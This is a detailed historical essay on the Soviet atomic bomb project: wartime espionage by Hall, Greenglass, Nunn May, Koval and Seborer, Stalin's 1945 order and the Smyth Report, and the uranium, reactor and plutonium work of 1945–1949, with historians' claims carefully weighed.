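A KGB cable of 12 November 1944 identifies Hall by name as the 19-year-old son of a furrier. It reports that he had already handed over an account of the laboratory and a list of its leading staff. His Harvard friend Saville Sax became his courier, and they arranged meetings using coded references to Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. In December, Hall delivered an update on the plutonium bomb. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* describes this as probably the first atomic secret to leave Los Alamos, but the cable shows that he had passed on information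 about the laboratory a month earlier. Fuchs was still out of contact, so Hall was briefly the better placed of the two.

In August 1945 Lona Cohen, an American communist who worked for the KGB, collected a sketch and documents from Hall in Albuquerque. Agents were searching passengers at the railway station, so she hid the papers in a box of tissues. She pretended to have lost her ticket, and a policeman ended up handing her the box.

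Hall went to the University of Chicago in 1946 to study for a doctorate, and the KGB noted the following year that it had lost the access he provided. He was never tried. Gold could not identify him, because Hall had used other couriers, and the US government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables.

Hall explained his motives about 50 years later, in a written statement that an American monopoly "was dangerous and should be prevented". Wellerstein is wary of this explanation because the balance of power was an easier reason to give in 1997 than in 1944, and he suspects that Hall, then a clever teenager, acted partly out of ego. Although the cables prove that Hall was a spy, the account of his motives rests largely on what he said as an old man.

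### David Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg

Greenglass was a machinist from New York who had joined the Young Communist League at 16. The Army drafted him and, in the summer of 1944, sent him to Los Alamos, where he made moulds for the explosive charges of the implosion bomb. He did not know what the charges were for until his wife, Ruth, told him.

Ruth Greenglass had heard it from her husband's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, an electrical engineer who ran a large ring of industrial and military spies for the KGB. His handlers had asked him to look for people on the atomic project. Army security already knew he was a communist, so he could not safely visit New Mexico himself. Ruth went instead and put the proposal to her husband, who agreed fully when he came home on leave late in 1944.

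Gold visited Greenglass in Albuquerque in June 1945, on the same trip that he saw Fuchs. Greenglass supplied sketches and written descriptions of the moulds, a list of scientists at the laboratory, and another of people who might be willing to spy. He testified that he had also passed on a diagram of the whole bomb with an explanation. He took $850 in all during the war, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought money may have been a real inducement in his case.

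Greenglass's diagram was probably less damaging than it sounds. He had no scientific training, and when a Soviet official asked him for a formula concerning the explosive charges, he could not provide it. When Moscow sent Gold back to see Fuchs, Gold offered to visit Greenglass too, but his superior said it was not worth the trouble. The committee therefore ranked Greenglass below the other spies it knew about, though it acknowledged that he might have understood some practical details of making the moulds that Fuchs did not.

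The evidence that David Greenglass was a spy is good, since Harry Gold identified him and Soviet records list him under the cover name "Caliber". His testimony about other people needs more caution, because he gave it while trying to keep his wife out of prison.

Rosenberg also recruited Russell McNutt, a civil engineer, and urged him to take a job with Kellex, where he helped design the plants at Oak Ridge. The KGB wanted McNutt to move there, but he had money invested in a holiday resort in upstate New York and preferred to stay near it. His spying remained unknown until historians read Vassiliev's notebooks.

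### Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo in Montreal

The British government set up a laboratory in Montreal in 1942 to study heavy-water reactors, and after 1943 the laboratory worked closely with the Americans. Nunn May, a British physicist and secret communist, was a senior member of the laboratory's nuclear physics division from January 1943 until September 1945. He visited the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago three times and knew about some of the problems engineers had met in designing the Hanford reactors.

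Shortly before the war ended, Nunn May gave a GRU officer a report on atomic energy as he understood it, along with samples of uranium-235 and of uranium-233, an artificial isotope that can also sustain a chain reaction. The officer made him take $500. Nunn May seems to have believed that an ally deserved the information and that scientists ought to share their results. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed Nunn May, who then confessed.

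The contents of his report are less certain. He claimed that most of it was about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not believe him, because he had known far more than had been published even by 1951, and thought it prudent to assume that he had told Moscow nearly everything important. That assumption was sensible for security purposes, but it is not evidence that he did so. Andrews, Andrews and Mason (2021) judge in *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* that information from Montreal was worth less than information from Los Alamos, since it had little to do with weapon design.

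Nobody has proved that Pontecorvo spied. He was an Italian physicist who joined the Montreal laboratory in 1943, helped design its large heavy-water reactor, and later moved to Harwell. In September 1950 he secretly travelled with his wife and three children through Sweden and Finland to the Soviet Union. He always denied passing secrets and said he had never worked on weapons.

The case against Bruno Pontecorvo rests on his flight, his communist relatives and his knowledge of reactors. The Joint Committee conceded that he might have betrayed nothing before he left, yet it ranked him second only to Fuchs, partly because Moscow could now use his memory and talent. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb a year before he arrived, so neither could have helped to build it.

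### George Koval and the GRU's other sources

Koval was born in the United States to communist parents, who moved the family to a Jewish settlement in the Soviet Far East in the early 1930s. He studied engineering in Moscow, where the GRU recruited him, and returned to America under his own name. The Army drafted him, noticed his technical ability, and by chance assigned him to the Manhattan Project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Ohio until 1946. Soviet intelligence later recalled him, and the FBI did not suspect him until years afterward.

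Koval's job would have given him a wide view of the plants, but it is hard to say what he reported. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that historians know almost nothing about GRU operations, and that he was unsure how much of Koval's story was reliable. It is also hard to say what Hiskey reported. He worked at Columbia and then in Chicago. After FBI agents saw him meeting Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, the Army promptly called him up from the reserves and posted him to rural Canada.

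When the FBI secretly searched Adams's New York flat in 1944, it found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. They may have come from Koval or from Oscar Seborer, who was working there at the time.

### Oscar Seborer

Seborer was the youngest son of a Polish Jewish family in New York that had many ties to the Communist Party. He was studying electrical engineering when he joined the Army in 1942. He served at Oak Ridge before starting work at Los Alamos on 21 December 1944. His group there developed the circuits that fired the implosion bomb's detonators. He also helped take measurements at the July 1945 test.

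The first sign that Oscar Seborer had been a spy came in the 1950s from Jack Childs, an FBI informant in the American Communist Party. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, asked Childs to help trace the Seborer brothers, who had left for the Soviet bloc. In 1955 Needleman wrote Oscar's name on a piece of paper with a note that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed one of his conversations with Childs.

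Vassiliev's notebooks contain a 1947 KGB message about a source called "Godsend", one of three brothers in a group that someone at Amtorg had organised. Godsend had provided information from Los Alamos, and Moscow wanted to know whether he could get a job there again. Seborer applied for one in May 1947 and withdrew his application a month later. Klehr and Haynes identified Godsend as Seborer from these clues, and the match is convincing even though no document gives both his name and the cover name.

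According to the 1947 message, the group had hardly been used for espionage, which is difficult to square with Needleman's boast. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer had worked for the GRU before the KGB took over in 1945, but their evidence is circumstantial. They say they do not know what he supplied.

Newspapers made stronger claims about Seborer. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, based on a *New York Times* story of November 2019, credited his work with helping to end the American monopoly. In January 2020 the *New York Times* wrote that he had most likely known more than the other three Los Alamos spies, and that his knowledge had been crucial to how quickly the Soviets built their bomb.

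Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, found no support for this in the papers behind the story, an exchange of letters from 1956. In them, a laboratory official said that someone in Seborer's last division could have deduced the basic idea of implosion, which is much less than understanding the bomb. Seborer was a junior technician who would have known a few electronic components well, and almost nothing about plutonium production or the physics of the weapon. Carr considers Seborer's information about as valuable as Greenglass's. He bases this on the access that Seborer's job officially gave him. A determined spy might have seen more, especially as staff could leave safes open while an authorised person was watching, but there is no evidence that Seborer did.

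### How Moscow checked its sources

Beria suspected early on that the reports were a trap, so the KGB needed corroboration, and the notebooks show it looking for this from the start. In November 1941 its New York station passed on gossip from a communist doctor that the American chemist Harold Urey was in London working on an enormously powerful explosive. Officers in Moscow guessed that this meant uranium-235 and asked London to check through John Cairncross, their source in Lord Hankey's office. Cairncross could not find out why Urey had come, but by mid-December the London station had confirmed that he had been there in connection with uranium-235.

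In March 1942, while walking to the subway with a friend who was in touch with the KGB, Hiskey said that he was working on a "radio-active bomb" that might melt buildings for hundreds of miles around, and that Germany was far ahead. Moscow replied four days after New York cabled the story. It already had British material for comparison, and it judged that the work was real but that Hiskey had exaggerated the progress. It also asked seven questions, including how the Americans separated uranium-235, how a bomb would be set off, and what anyone knew about the German work.

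By August 1943 the KGB's main source was Engelbert Broda, an Austrian communist. He worked in Cambridge as Hans von Halban's assistant and could read the bulletins on American progress that the United States sent to Britain. One of his reports left London on 10 January 1943, two months before Kurchatov reviewed the intelligence and took a new interest in Halban's heavy-water experiments. Broda is therefore a likely source for the material on those experiments, though Vassiliev's notes do not show that the report reached Kurchatov.

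The KGB was sometimes selective about its sources. Boris Podolsky, a well-known theoretical physicist in Cincinnati, gave the Soviet embassy a paper on gaseous diffusion and asked for a scientific post in the Soviet Union. Moscow wanted him to find work on the American project instead. By November 1943 it had decided that he was unreliable and cared only about money.

Haynes calls the KGB's sources at Los Alamos an ideal combination. With only one source, nobody in Moscow could have known whether he was exaggerating, mistaken or a double agent. Fuchs (a senior theorist), Hall (a junior experimenter) and Greenglass (a machinist) described the same bomb, and none of them knew that the others were spying. If their accounts agreed, the American authorities could have planted the story only by controlling all three.

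Agreement between sources could not, however, expose a mistake that the Americans had made themselves. Wellerstein writes that Soviet scientists never entirely trusted the material and independently repeated the work. Late in 1945 a Soviet physicist also openly put a list of questions to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised Los Alamos and was not a spy. Kurchatov (1945) evaluated the answers, picked out a remark about how effectively a bomb would use its uranium, and recommended that three leading theorists analyse it.

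### Reactors and plutonium chemistry

The known spies were poorly placed to explain how to make plutonium. No identified source worked at Hanford, and Fuchs's knowledge of production was mainly about uranium-235. In a 1951 report, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy observed that without an informant on reactors, the Soviet Union would have had a broad gap to fill on its own. The committee suggested that Pontecorvo might have been that informant but had no proof. Elsewhere in the report, it assumed that the spies had given Moscow much of the experience gained at Hanford, which is more than its evidence supports.

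Spies in the Montreal laboratory could have passed on a good deal about heavy-water reactors, but much less about separating plutonium from used uranium. Andrews and colleagues point out that the Americans kept this chemistry from the laboratory, whose scientists had to invent their own process. Hiskey, who worked in Chicago, where American scientists designed the first reactors, might have been more useful to the GRU, but nobody outside its archive knows what he passed.

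Some information on reactors reached Moscow, since Kurchatov and Kikoin thought by August 1945 that they could start designing a graphite reactor from foreign data. The published record does not show who supplied it, and the people behind several cover names in the Venona cables remain unidentified.

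## Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and Stalin's order of August 1945

Stalin had known about the American bomb project for years when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later he signed an order making a Soviet bomb the state's highest priority. The bombing had mainly changed what Soviet leaders believed and feared, and Kurchatov's physicists knew little more about building a bomb than they had in July.

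### What Stalin knew at Potsdam

Stalin met Truman and Winston Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, in the second half of July. Shortly beforehand, Beria received a summary of several agents' reports on the coming American test. It gave the date as 10 July, six days too early, and described a plutonium bomb with an expected force of 5 kilotons of TNT, about a quarter of the actual force. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin apparently saw the summary before he left for Potsdam, though this is not certain. Shamberg writes that Soviet intelligence also told Stalin about the test, but Holloway has found no good evidence of when Stalin learned that it had succeeded.

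On 24 July Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about the reply. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter said Stalin merely nodded. Three Soviet participants, Georgy Zhukov, Molotov and Andrei Gromyko, wrote in their memoirs that Stalin later spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books mentions a Russian history professor, a junior official at Potsdam, who claimed to have overheard Stalin sending an order to speed up the project. The reviewer gave the claim little weight because the professor's book contained many serious errors.

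Stalin's military plans suggest that he did not expect the bomb to matter so soon. He was preparing to attack Japan in return for territory and rights in Manchuria that Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him at Yalta. According to Holloway, the conversation with Truman did not change the planned date of the attack, 10 August. After Hiroshima, Stalin brought it forward by 48 hours because he feared that Japan would surrender first. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew in advance of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

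### The order of 20 August

Stalin's order, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), created a Special Committee to direct all work on atomic energy and, under it, a First Chief Directorate to run the laboratories, mines and factories. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has an English translation.

Beria chaired the committee. Its nine members included Georgi Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party's apparatus, and Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, who could give the project priority for materials. Only two members were scientists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Most of the other leading physicists and chemists sat on a Technical Council, which examined plans before the committee decided on them. Boris Vannikov, the commissar for munitions, gave up that post to head the First Chief Directorate.

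The order exempted the project from much of the bureaucracy that had delayed Kurchatov during the war. The committee had its own account at the State Bank, and the directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. No other organisation could interfere in the directorate's work or ask about it without special permission. The committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the directorate should take over. It was also to look for uranium in the Soviet Union and exploit deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries.

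A final clause put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and the uranium industry. Two rival services, the NKGB (later the KGB) and the GRU (military intelligence), now had to answer to him on this subject. In September the committee set up Bureau No. 2 to translate and process the foreign material.

The Special Committee was powerful because it answered directly to Stalin. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, count more than 140 meetings before the leadership abolished it on 26 June 1953, at the session where Beria was arrested. Beria was a feared secret policeman and, by several accounts, a very able manager. Shamberg quotes Khariton and a co-author calling him both the personification of evil and a first-class organiser who saw every job through. Everyone who worked for him knew that failure could lead to a prison camp.

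### The argument that the most important secret was feasibility

The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote the official American account of the project, argued in 1962 that the United States had given away its most important secret by using the bomb. Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, called this "the great disclosure". The argument runs as follows:

1. By 1940 scientists in many countries knew the basic principles of fission, explosive chain reactions and isotope separation, and some expected plutonium to behave like uranium-235.
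2. Nobody knew whether these principles would yield a practical weapon. A government that paid for the attempt might spend a fortune and get nothing.
3. Hiroshima removed that risk. It also showed that the money would buy a weapon capable of destroying a city, and it settled the doubts of leaders who could not judge the physics themselves.
4. A large industrial country with good scientists and engineers, once certain of success, could eventually build a bomb.

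Any remaining secrets could therefore affect only how long other countries took. Smyth thought that neither spying nor American publications had mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He had an interest in this conclusion, since critics had accused him of publishing too much. But he conceded that more secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or by a year or two. That seemed unimportant to him by 1962, but in 1949 a two-year delay would have extended the monopoly by half.

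Even if this argument is right, a rival still had to design a bomb and find uranium. The destruction of Hiroshima revealed no design information, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium.

Soviet behaviour before Hiroshima is harder to reconcile with the argument that knowing a bomb was possible was enough to prompt a crash programme. Moscow had known since October 1941 that the MAUD Committee thought a bomb feasible, yet it did not start a crash programme during the war. The German invasion explains much of the delay, but in May 1945, with Germany defeated, Beria and Kurchatov were still asking for only 400 more people.

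One explanation is that Soviet leaders had been told a bomb was possible but did not believe it strongly enough to pay for one. The American response to the same British report supports this. Holloway points out that Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, briefed Roosevelt on the British findings in October 1941, the month they reached Moscow. Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. Roosevelt had the report from an ally and from advisers he trusted, while Beria had it from spies he suspected of passing him disinformation. No foreign intelligence service could have faked the destruction of Hiroshima. Trust cannot account for the whole difference, however, because the United States also had far more resources to spare in 1941.

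Hiroshima also gave Stalin a new reason to want a bomb. According to Holloway, Stalin feared that Washington would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, though he did not expect the United States to attack soon and thought another world war might come in 20 or 30 years. This fear would have been a reason to hurry even if he had never doubted that a bomb would work. Because Stalin received proof that the bomb worked on the same day that it became a threat, we cannot tell how much either alone would have influenced him. Before then, even accurate reports that a bomb was feasible had not been enough to start a crash programme.

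The wartime reports still had some value after Hiroshima. Moscow had already acted on them to some extent, so Stalin's order went to an existing laboratory with a scientific director and a list of methods to try.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government published Smyth's account of how it had built the bomb. Smyth had begun it in 1944 at the request of the project's leaders. Truman approved its release on the advice of Bush, Groves and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Officials considered the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, too revealing to print in advance. They planned to rubber-stamp it on the copies at the last moment but almost never did, so the report appeared under its long subtitle. Princeton University Press reissued it in September as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

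People who wanted more openness and people who wanted less both supported the report. Smyth believed that citizens could not make sensible decisions about atomic weapons without knowing the basic facts. Groves did not expect so many people to keep such a spectacular secret, and wanted an official limit on what they could say. In his foreword, he threatened prosecution under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed more. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, found that Groves even asked for more scientists to be named in the text. He feared that people who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets while claiming it.

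The table sets out what the report disclosed and withheld, based mainly on the accounts by Smyth and Wellerstein.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Basic principles | Nearly all numerical constants in the Los Alamos chapter |
| Enrichment | The methods used and roughly how they worked | The nature of the barriers used in gaseous diffusion |
| Reactors | The general method of making plutonium | The effect of xenon on the Hanford reactors |
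| Chemistry and metallurgy | Very little | The metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry |
| Bomb design | Critical mass and a vague account of the gun method | Implosion |

The report's omissions are still disputed. In *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, Graham (2025) calls the report an intelligence operation that made it harder for other countries to build a bomb. She argues that it misled readers by presenting the bomb as the work of physicists and leaving out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. In a reply printed below her article, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel objects that the information was accurate and that the report's purpose was to mark the limits of secrecy. Von Hippel has the better case on the word "misinformation", because Smyth told readers in his preface that secrecy had affected both the details and the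 general emphasis. But Graham is right that the selection gave the public a distorted picture of the work.

The Smyth Report is unlikely to have misled Moscow about the bomb, because Beria received a detailed description of the implosion design in October 1945. A state railway publisher issued a Russian translation of the report in 1946 as *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei*. It circulated widely enough for the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn to read a copy in a labour camp.

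Soviet specialists studied the Smyth Report closely. The August edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, caused by fission products, nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from operating. This sentence was deleted from the Princeton edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version includes the sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that the Soviet Union certainly had the information. Smyth later listed the xenon effect among the secrets his report had kept. He was only partly right, because the first edition did not identify xenon but did warn that this kind of poisoning could cause serious trouble in a large reactor.

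According to the 1995 review of Holloway's book, the Smyth Report and secret intelligence both helped Soviet scientists choose among possible methods. The report's contribution is hard to separate from that of the spies, since Kurchatov and Kikoin already had a list of foreign methods in August 1945. It probably helped most by confirming which of those methods the Americans had built. It was also easier to use than stolen papers, because Kurchatov did not have to hide a published book from his staff.

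### Kapitsa's objection and Stalin's reply

Kapitsa did not want to follow the American route. He was better known abroad than Kurchatov, having spent 13 years at Cambridge, where he worked with Ernest Rutherford. When he visited home in 1934, the Soviet authorities refused to let him go back to Cambridge. During the war he ran a government agency that produced oxygen for industry by a process he had invented, and he was used to writing to Stalin when officials obstructed him.

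Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on 3 October 1945, complaining that Beria did not respect scientists and asking to leave the project. Stalin did not reply, so Kapitsa wrote again on 25 November. Holloway, who described the letters in The New York Review of Books in 1990, says Kapitsa's main objection was that the project was unimaginatively copying the Americans when it should be looking for a cheaper and quicker route. Kapitsa wanted to concentrate scarce people and materials in one direction and give scientists authority over administrators' decisions. He acknowledged Beria's energy, but compared him to a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter.

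Kapitsa's concern about resources was reasonable, since the country was short of uranium and specialists, and pursuing several methods at once used up both. The later success of the centrifuge also suggests that better methods than the American ones were possible. But Hiroshima had proved only that the American methods worked. By following them, Kurchatov could know that each stage was achievable, whereas an original route would have brought back some of the risk that the bombing had removed.

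Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee and the Technical Council in December. On 25 January 1946 he saw Kurchatov for an hour, with Molotov and Beria present. Kurchatov (1946) described the conversation in personal notes, published in English as *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov ... and Stalin*. Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale", with the broadest possible support, and not to look for cheap methods or spend time on refinements, since all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, had been crude at first. He also promised rewards, saying that the state had suffered greatly but could still let several thousand people live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. Kurchatov praises Stalin's love for Russia and Lenin, so the notes are hardly neutral minutes, but they clearly show that Stalin put speed before cost.

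The notes also record doubts about whether Kapitsa and some other physicists were working for the good of the country. Beria had been spreading a rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to build a bomb, and some people in the West later took this to mean that he had refused on moral grounds. Holloway finds no support for that in the letters, where Kapitsa objects to Beria's management and to copying the Americans. Personal ambition may also have played a part. Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but lacked the power to run it his way, and his son told PBS that he and Beria were rivals.

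Beria asked permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin refused and said, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." In August 1946, after a commission had condemned his oxygen process, Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute. He did research in a small laboratory at his country house until after Stalin's death, and regained the directorship in 1955.

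## Uranium, reactors and plutonium: building the Soviet industry, 1945 to 1949

Kurchatov needed about 200 tons of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for the first production reactor. According to Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Kurchatov started with 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war. Stalin's order of August 1945 gave the project money and authority, but neither could produce uranium quickly. For the next three years, progress depended mainly on how fast the Soviet Union could find and refine uranium and turn a little of it into plutonium.

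### Finding uranium

The only working Soviet uranium mines were in the mountains of Central Asia. Shamberg reports that on 2 April 1945 they had 565 workers, including builders, and no roads or housing. Donkeys, and occasionally camels, carried the ore down on paths. A donkey could carry at most 100 kilograms. Even rich ore was only about 0.1 per cent uranium, so a full load contained roughly 100 grams of the metal. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, puts output at 2 tons in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945.

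Few people volunteered for this work. In December 1944 Stalin transferred uranium mining to the NKVD, Beria's police commissariat, which ran the labour camps. The following May the government merged the Central Asian mines and processing plants into one enterprise, Combine No. 6, under an NKVD colonel, Boris Chirkov. By August 1945 he had 2,295 prisoners, whom the NKVD had picked from other camps for their experience in mining, chemistry and similar trades. The NKVD also sent Crimean Tatars, whom it had already deported from Crimea.

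Chirkov later recalled that Stalin told him Kurchatov had promised the leadership a bomb in about five years, provided he had uranium.

The first large supply of uranium came from Germany. In May 1945 Khariton and Kikoin, who were searching the Soviet zone with a team of specialists, found about 100 tons of uranium compounds hidden in a town called Neustadt. Some of the uranium had come from Belgium, where the German army had seized it. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Khariton remembered Kurchatov saying the find had saved a year in building the first reactor. Chernyshev also cites Khariton's recollection, but gives the saving as several years. One year is more plausible for this experimental reactor, because by the end of 1947 mines in Eastern Europe had supplied several times as much uranium as it needed.

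The Neustadt uranium was only part of what the Soviet Union took from Germany. Chernyshev counts 35 tons of metal and 300 tons of compounds altogether, enough to yield 150 to 200 tons of metal. If he is right, captured German stocks could have supplied most of the uranium Kurchatov needed for both reactors.

Mining had to supply the rest. In 1946 Soviet geologists found large uranium deposits on the Soviet-occupied side of the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet government also had agreements to mine uranium in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. The table gives Shamberg's figures, in tons of uranium.

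| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe, including East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | not given | 60.3 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 135.7 | 446.9 |
| 1949 | 200.3 | 978.5 |

The Central Asian figures may be too high. Medvedev thinks the 1947 figure of 66 tons is the weight of a concentrate that contained only about 25 tons of metal. That would put the foreign share of Soviet uranium at around 90 per cent, so Shamberg's higher figures fit better with Chernyshev's estimate that about 73 per cent of the uranium up to 1949 came from abroad. Most of the uranium was foreign on either reading, and even on the higher figures Central Asia would not have produced a total of 200 tons until late 1948, months after the production reactor started.

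Chernyshev concludes that a crash programme begun before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb much sooner, because the country had no uranium. This is convincing for the foreign uranium, which the Soviet Union could not get until it had defeated Germany, but less so for the uranium in Central Asia. Geologists had known about one deposit there since the beginning of the century, and the government had ordered mining in 1942 without supplying enough workers or equipment. If it had made the mines a priority in 1943, Kurchatov might have had enough uranium for a small reactor by the end of the war, but that would have taken people and machinery from the war against Germany.

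### The American attempt to keep uranium from Moscow

Groves believed uranium was scarce and tried to keep the world's supply in Western hands. The United States bought ore from the Belgian Congo, and Medvedev writes that it also gained control of the mining centres in Canada and South Africa. In December 1945 Groves claimed to control about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, another metal from which a reactor can make fissile material.

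The United States also tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. On 15 March 1945 the US Eighth Air Force sent 612 aircraft against Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where the Auer company processed uranium for the German project. They dropped almost 5,000 explosive bombs in 45 minutes, according to RealClearHistory's *Germany's WWII Duds Gets Deadlier* (2012). The raid also had an ordinary military purpose, because German soldiers left for the Eastern Front from the town's railway station. At the end of the war American troops advanced into Thuringia and Saxony, which were due to become part of the Soviet zone, and removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Groves ordered the bombing of the uranium plant, and that Soviet intelligence knew about both the raid and the removal of the oxide.

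These efforts caused the Soviet project real difficulty. The oxide from Thuringia and Saxony contained several times as much uranium as Kurchatov needed for his first two reactors, and would have ended the shortage in the summer of 1945. The bombing of Oranienburg wrecked the plant but achieved less, because Nikolaus Riehl, who had directed Auer's uranium work, survived and went to the Soviet Union with members of his staff.

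The policy failed mainly because uranium was much more common than Groves thought. Before the war, industry had little use for it, so few people had looked for it. Once governments made it a priority, geologists found it in many kinds of rock. Soviet officials even recruited mountaineers for the search. The Soviet Union also occupied or dominated the parts of Europe that held some of the best deposits, and American purchases in Africa could not block its access to them.

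Soviet leaders were also willing to mine very poor ore at almost any cost. In 1947 Combine No. 6 processed 176,600 tons of ore to get its 66 tons of uranium. Chernyshev estimates that by 1949 the Soviet Union had accumulated a quarter as much natural uranium as the United States, but that its supply that year had reached 86 per cent of the American figure.

### The F-1 reactor

Kurchatov needed his first reactor, the experimental F-1 at Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, to measure how a chain reaction behaved in uranium and graphite, and to make small samples of plutonium for the chemists. Shamberg writes that in July 1943, four months after asking for intelligence on plutonium, Kurchatov reviewed 237 American reports. They included 29 on reactors using uranium and graphite, 55 on the chemistry of uranium and 14 on plutonium and neptunium. Moscow therefore had material on reactors more than a year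 before the Hanford plant began operating.

The intelligence reports could not supply the materials for a reactor. Reactor graphite must be exceptionally pure, because traces of some elements, especially boron, absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to replace all its equipment to make graphite this pure, and had a suitable process by August 1945.

Uranium metal took longer. A Moscow institute had produced a first ingot of just over a kilogram in late 1944, but F-1 needed tens of tons. The government assigned production to Plant No. 12 at Elektrostal, near Moscow, where Riehl and other Germans helped develop the process. The captured uranium reached the Soviet Union at the end of 1945, but the plant did not master large-scale production of the metal until the second half of 1946, so refining held up the reactor for most of a year.

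The F-1 reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 25 December 1946, the first in continental Europe. Shamberg gives its load as 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite, while Chernyshev's figures are slightly higher. The reactor had no proper cooling system, so it could run at high power only in short bursts. Stalin kept the reaction secret because other governments would have learned from it that the Soviet Union could make plutonium.

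By then the project was well behind schedule. Chernyshev notes that the original 1945 plan had called for a bomb test in 1947. Stalin received the project's leaders in the Kremlin on 9 January 1947. The government had to postpone the deadline but did not punish anyone severely for the delay.

### The production reactor and its breakdowns

The government built its plutonium works, Combine No. 817, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The new town beside it was code-named Chelyabinsk-40. To save time, Kurchatov had the production reactor designed before F-1 was ready to test the physics. Design work began in March 1946 under Nikolai Dollezhal, who directed an institute for chemical machinery. Vannikov, the head of the First Chief Directorate, and Kurchatov lived near the site for more than a year while engineers installed and started the reactor.

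The reactor, known as "A", first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948, according to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011). Twelve days later it reached its planned thermal power of 100 megawatts. Most of its uranium came from captured German stocks and from mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Trouble began almost immediately. The uranium sat in aluminium tubes, cooled by flowing water. Nobody had tested aluminium for long under such heat and radiation, and the tubes corroded. Pieces of uranium swelled and broke, and water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the managers decided to replace all the tubes.

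The operators shut the reactor down on 20 January, according to Medvedev, and restarted it on 26 March, according to Diakov, about nine weeks later. The repair would have been much safer with more uranium, because the operators could then have dropped the whole load into the water basin beneath the reactor, as they normally did to empty it. But the fall could damage the thin metal casings and make the uranium unfit for reuse, and the project did not have enough fresh uranium for a second load.

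Beria, Vannikov, Kurchatov and Avraamy Zavenyagin, Vannikov's deputy, therefore decided to sacrifice the workers' health to save the uranium. For 39 days, men drew about 39,000 intensely radioactive pieces out through the top of the reactor and sorted them by hand. Efim Slavsky, the chief engineer, wrote in his memoirs that all the men at the plant took part, including thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov went into the reactor hall himself and examined damaged pieces one by one. He died in 1960, aged 57, and Medvedev thinks that radiation shortened his life.

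Medvedev also writes that the operation undoubtedly claimed more victims than the clean-up after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. He has no figures to support this and admits that the number is unknown. No record of the prisoners' doses has come to light.

The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949 with a small fraction of the plutonium that the United States had produced. Reactor A made 16.5 kilograms in 1948 and 19 kilograms in 1949, according to Diakov, while American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms by the end of 1949, by Chernyshev's count.

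### Separating the plutonium

The uranium stayed in the reactor for about 100 days, then cooled in water for another 30 to 40 before chemists could extract the plutonium. The known spies had supplied little information on how to do this. Khlopin, who had dismissed the Kharkov bomb proposal in 1941, led development of the process at his Radium Institute in Leningrad. In 1947 a pilot installation in Moscow extracted the first milligrams of plutonium from uranium that had been in F-1.

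The full-scale separation plant at Combine No. 817 received its first uranium on 22 December 1948. If the reactor had kept to its schedule, that uranium would have been ready in November, so the separation plant delayed the bomb by a few weeks at most.

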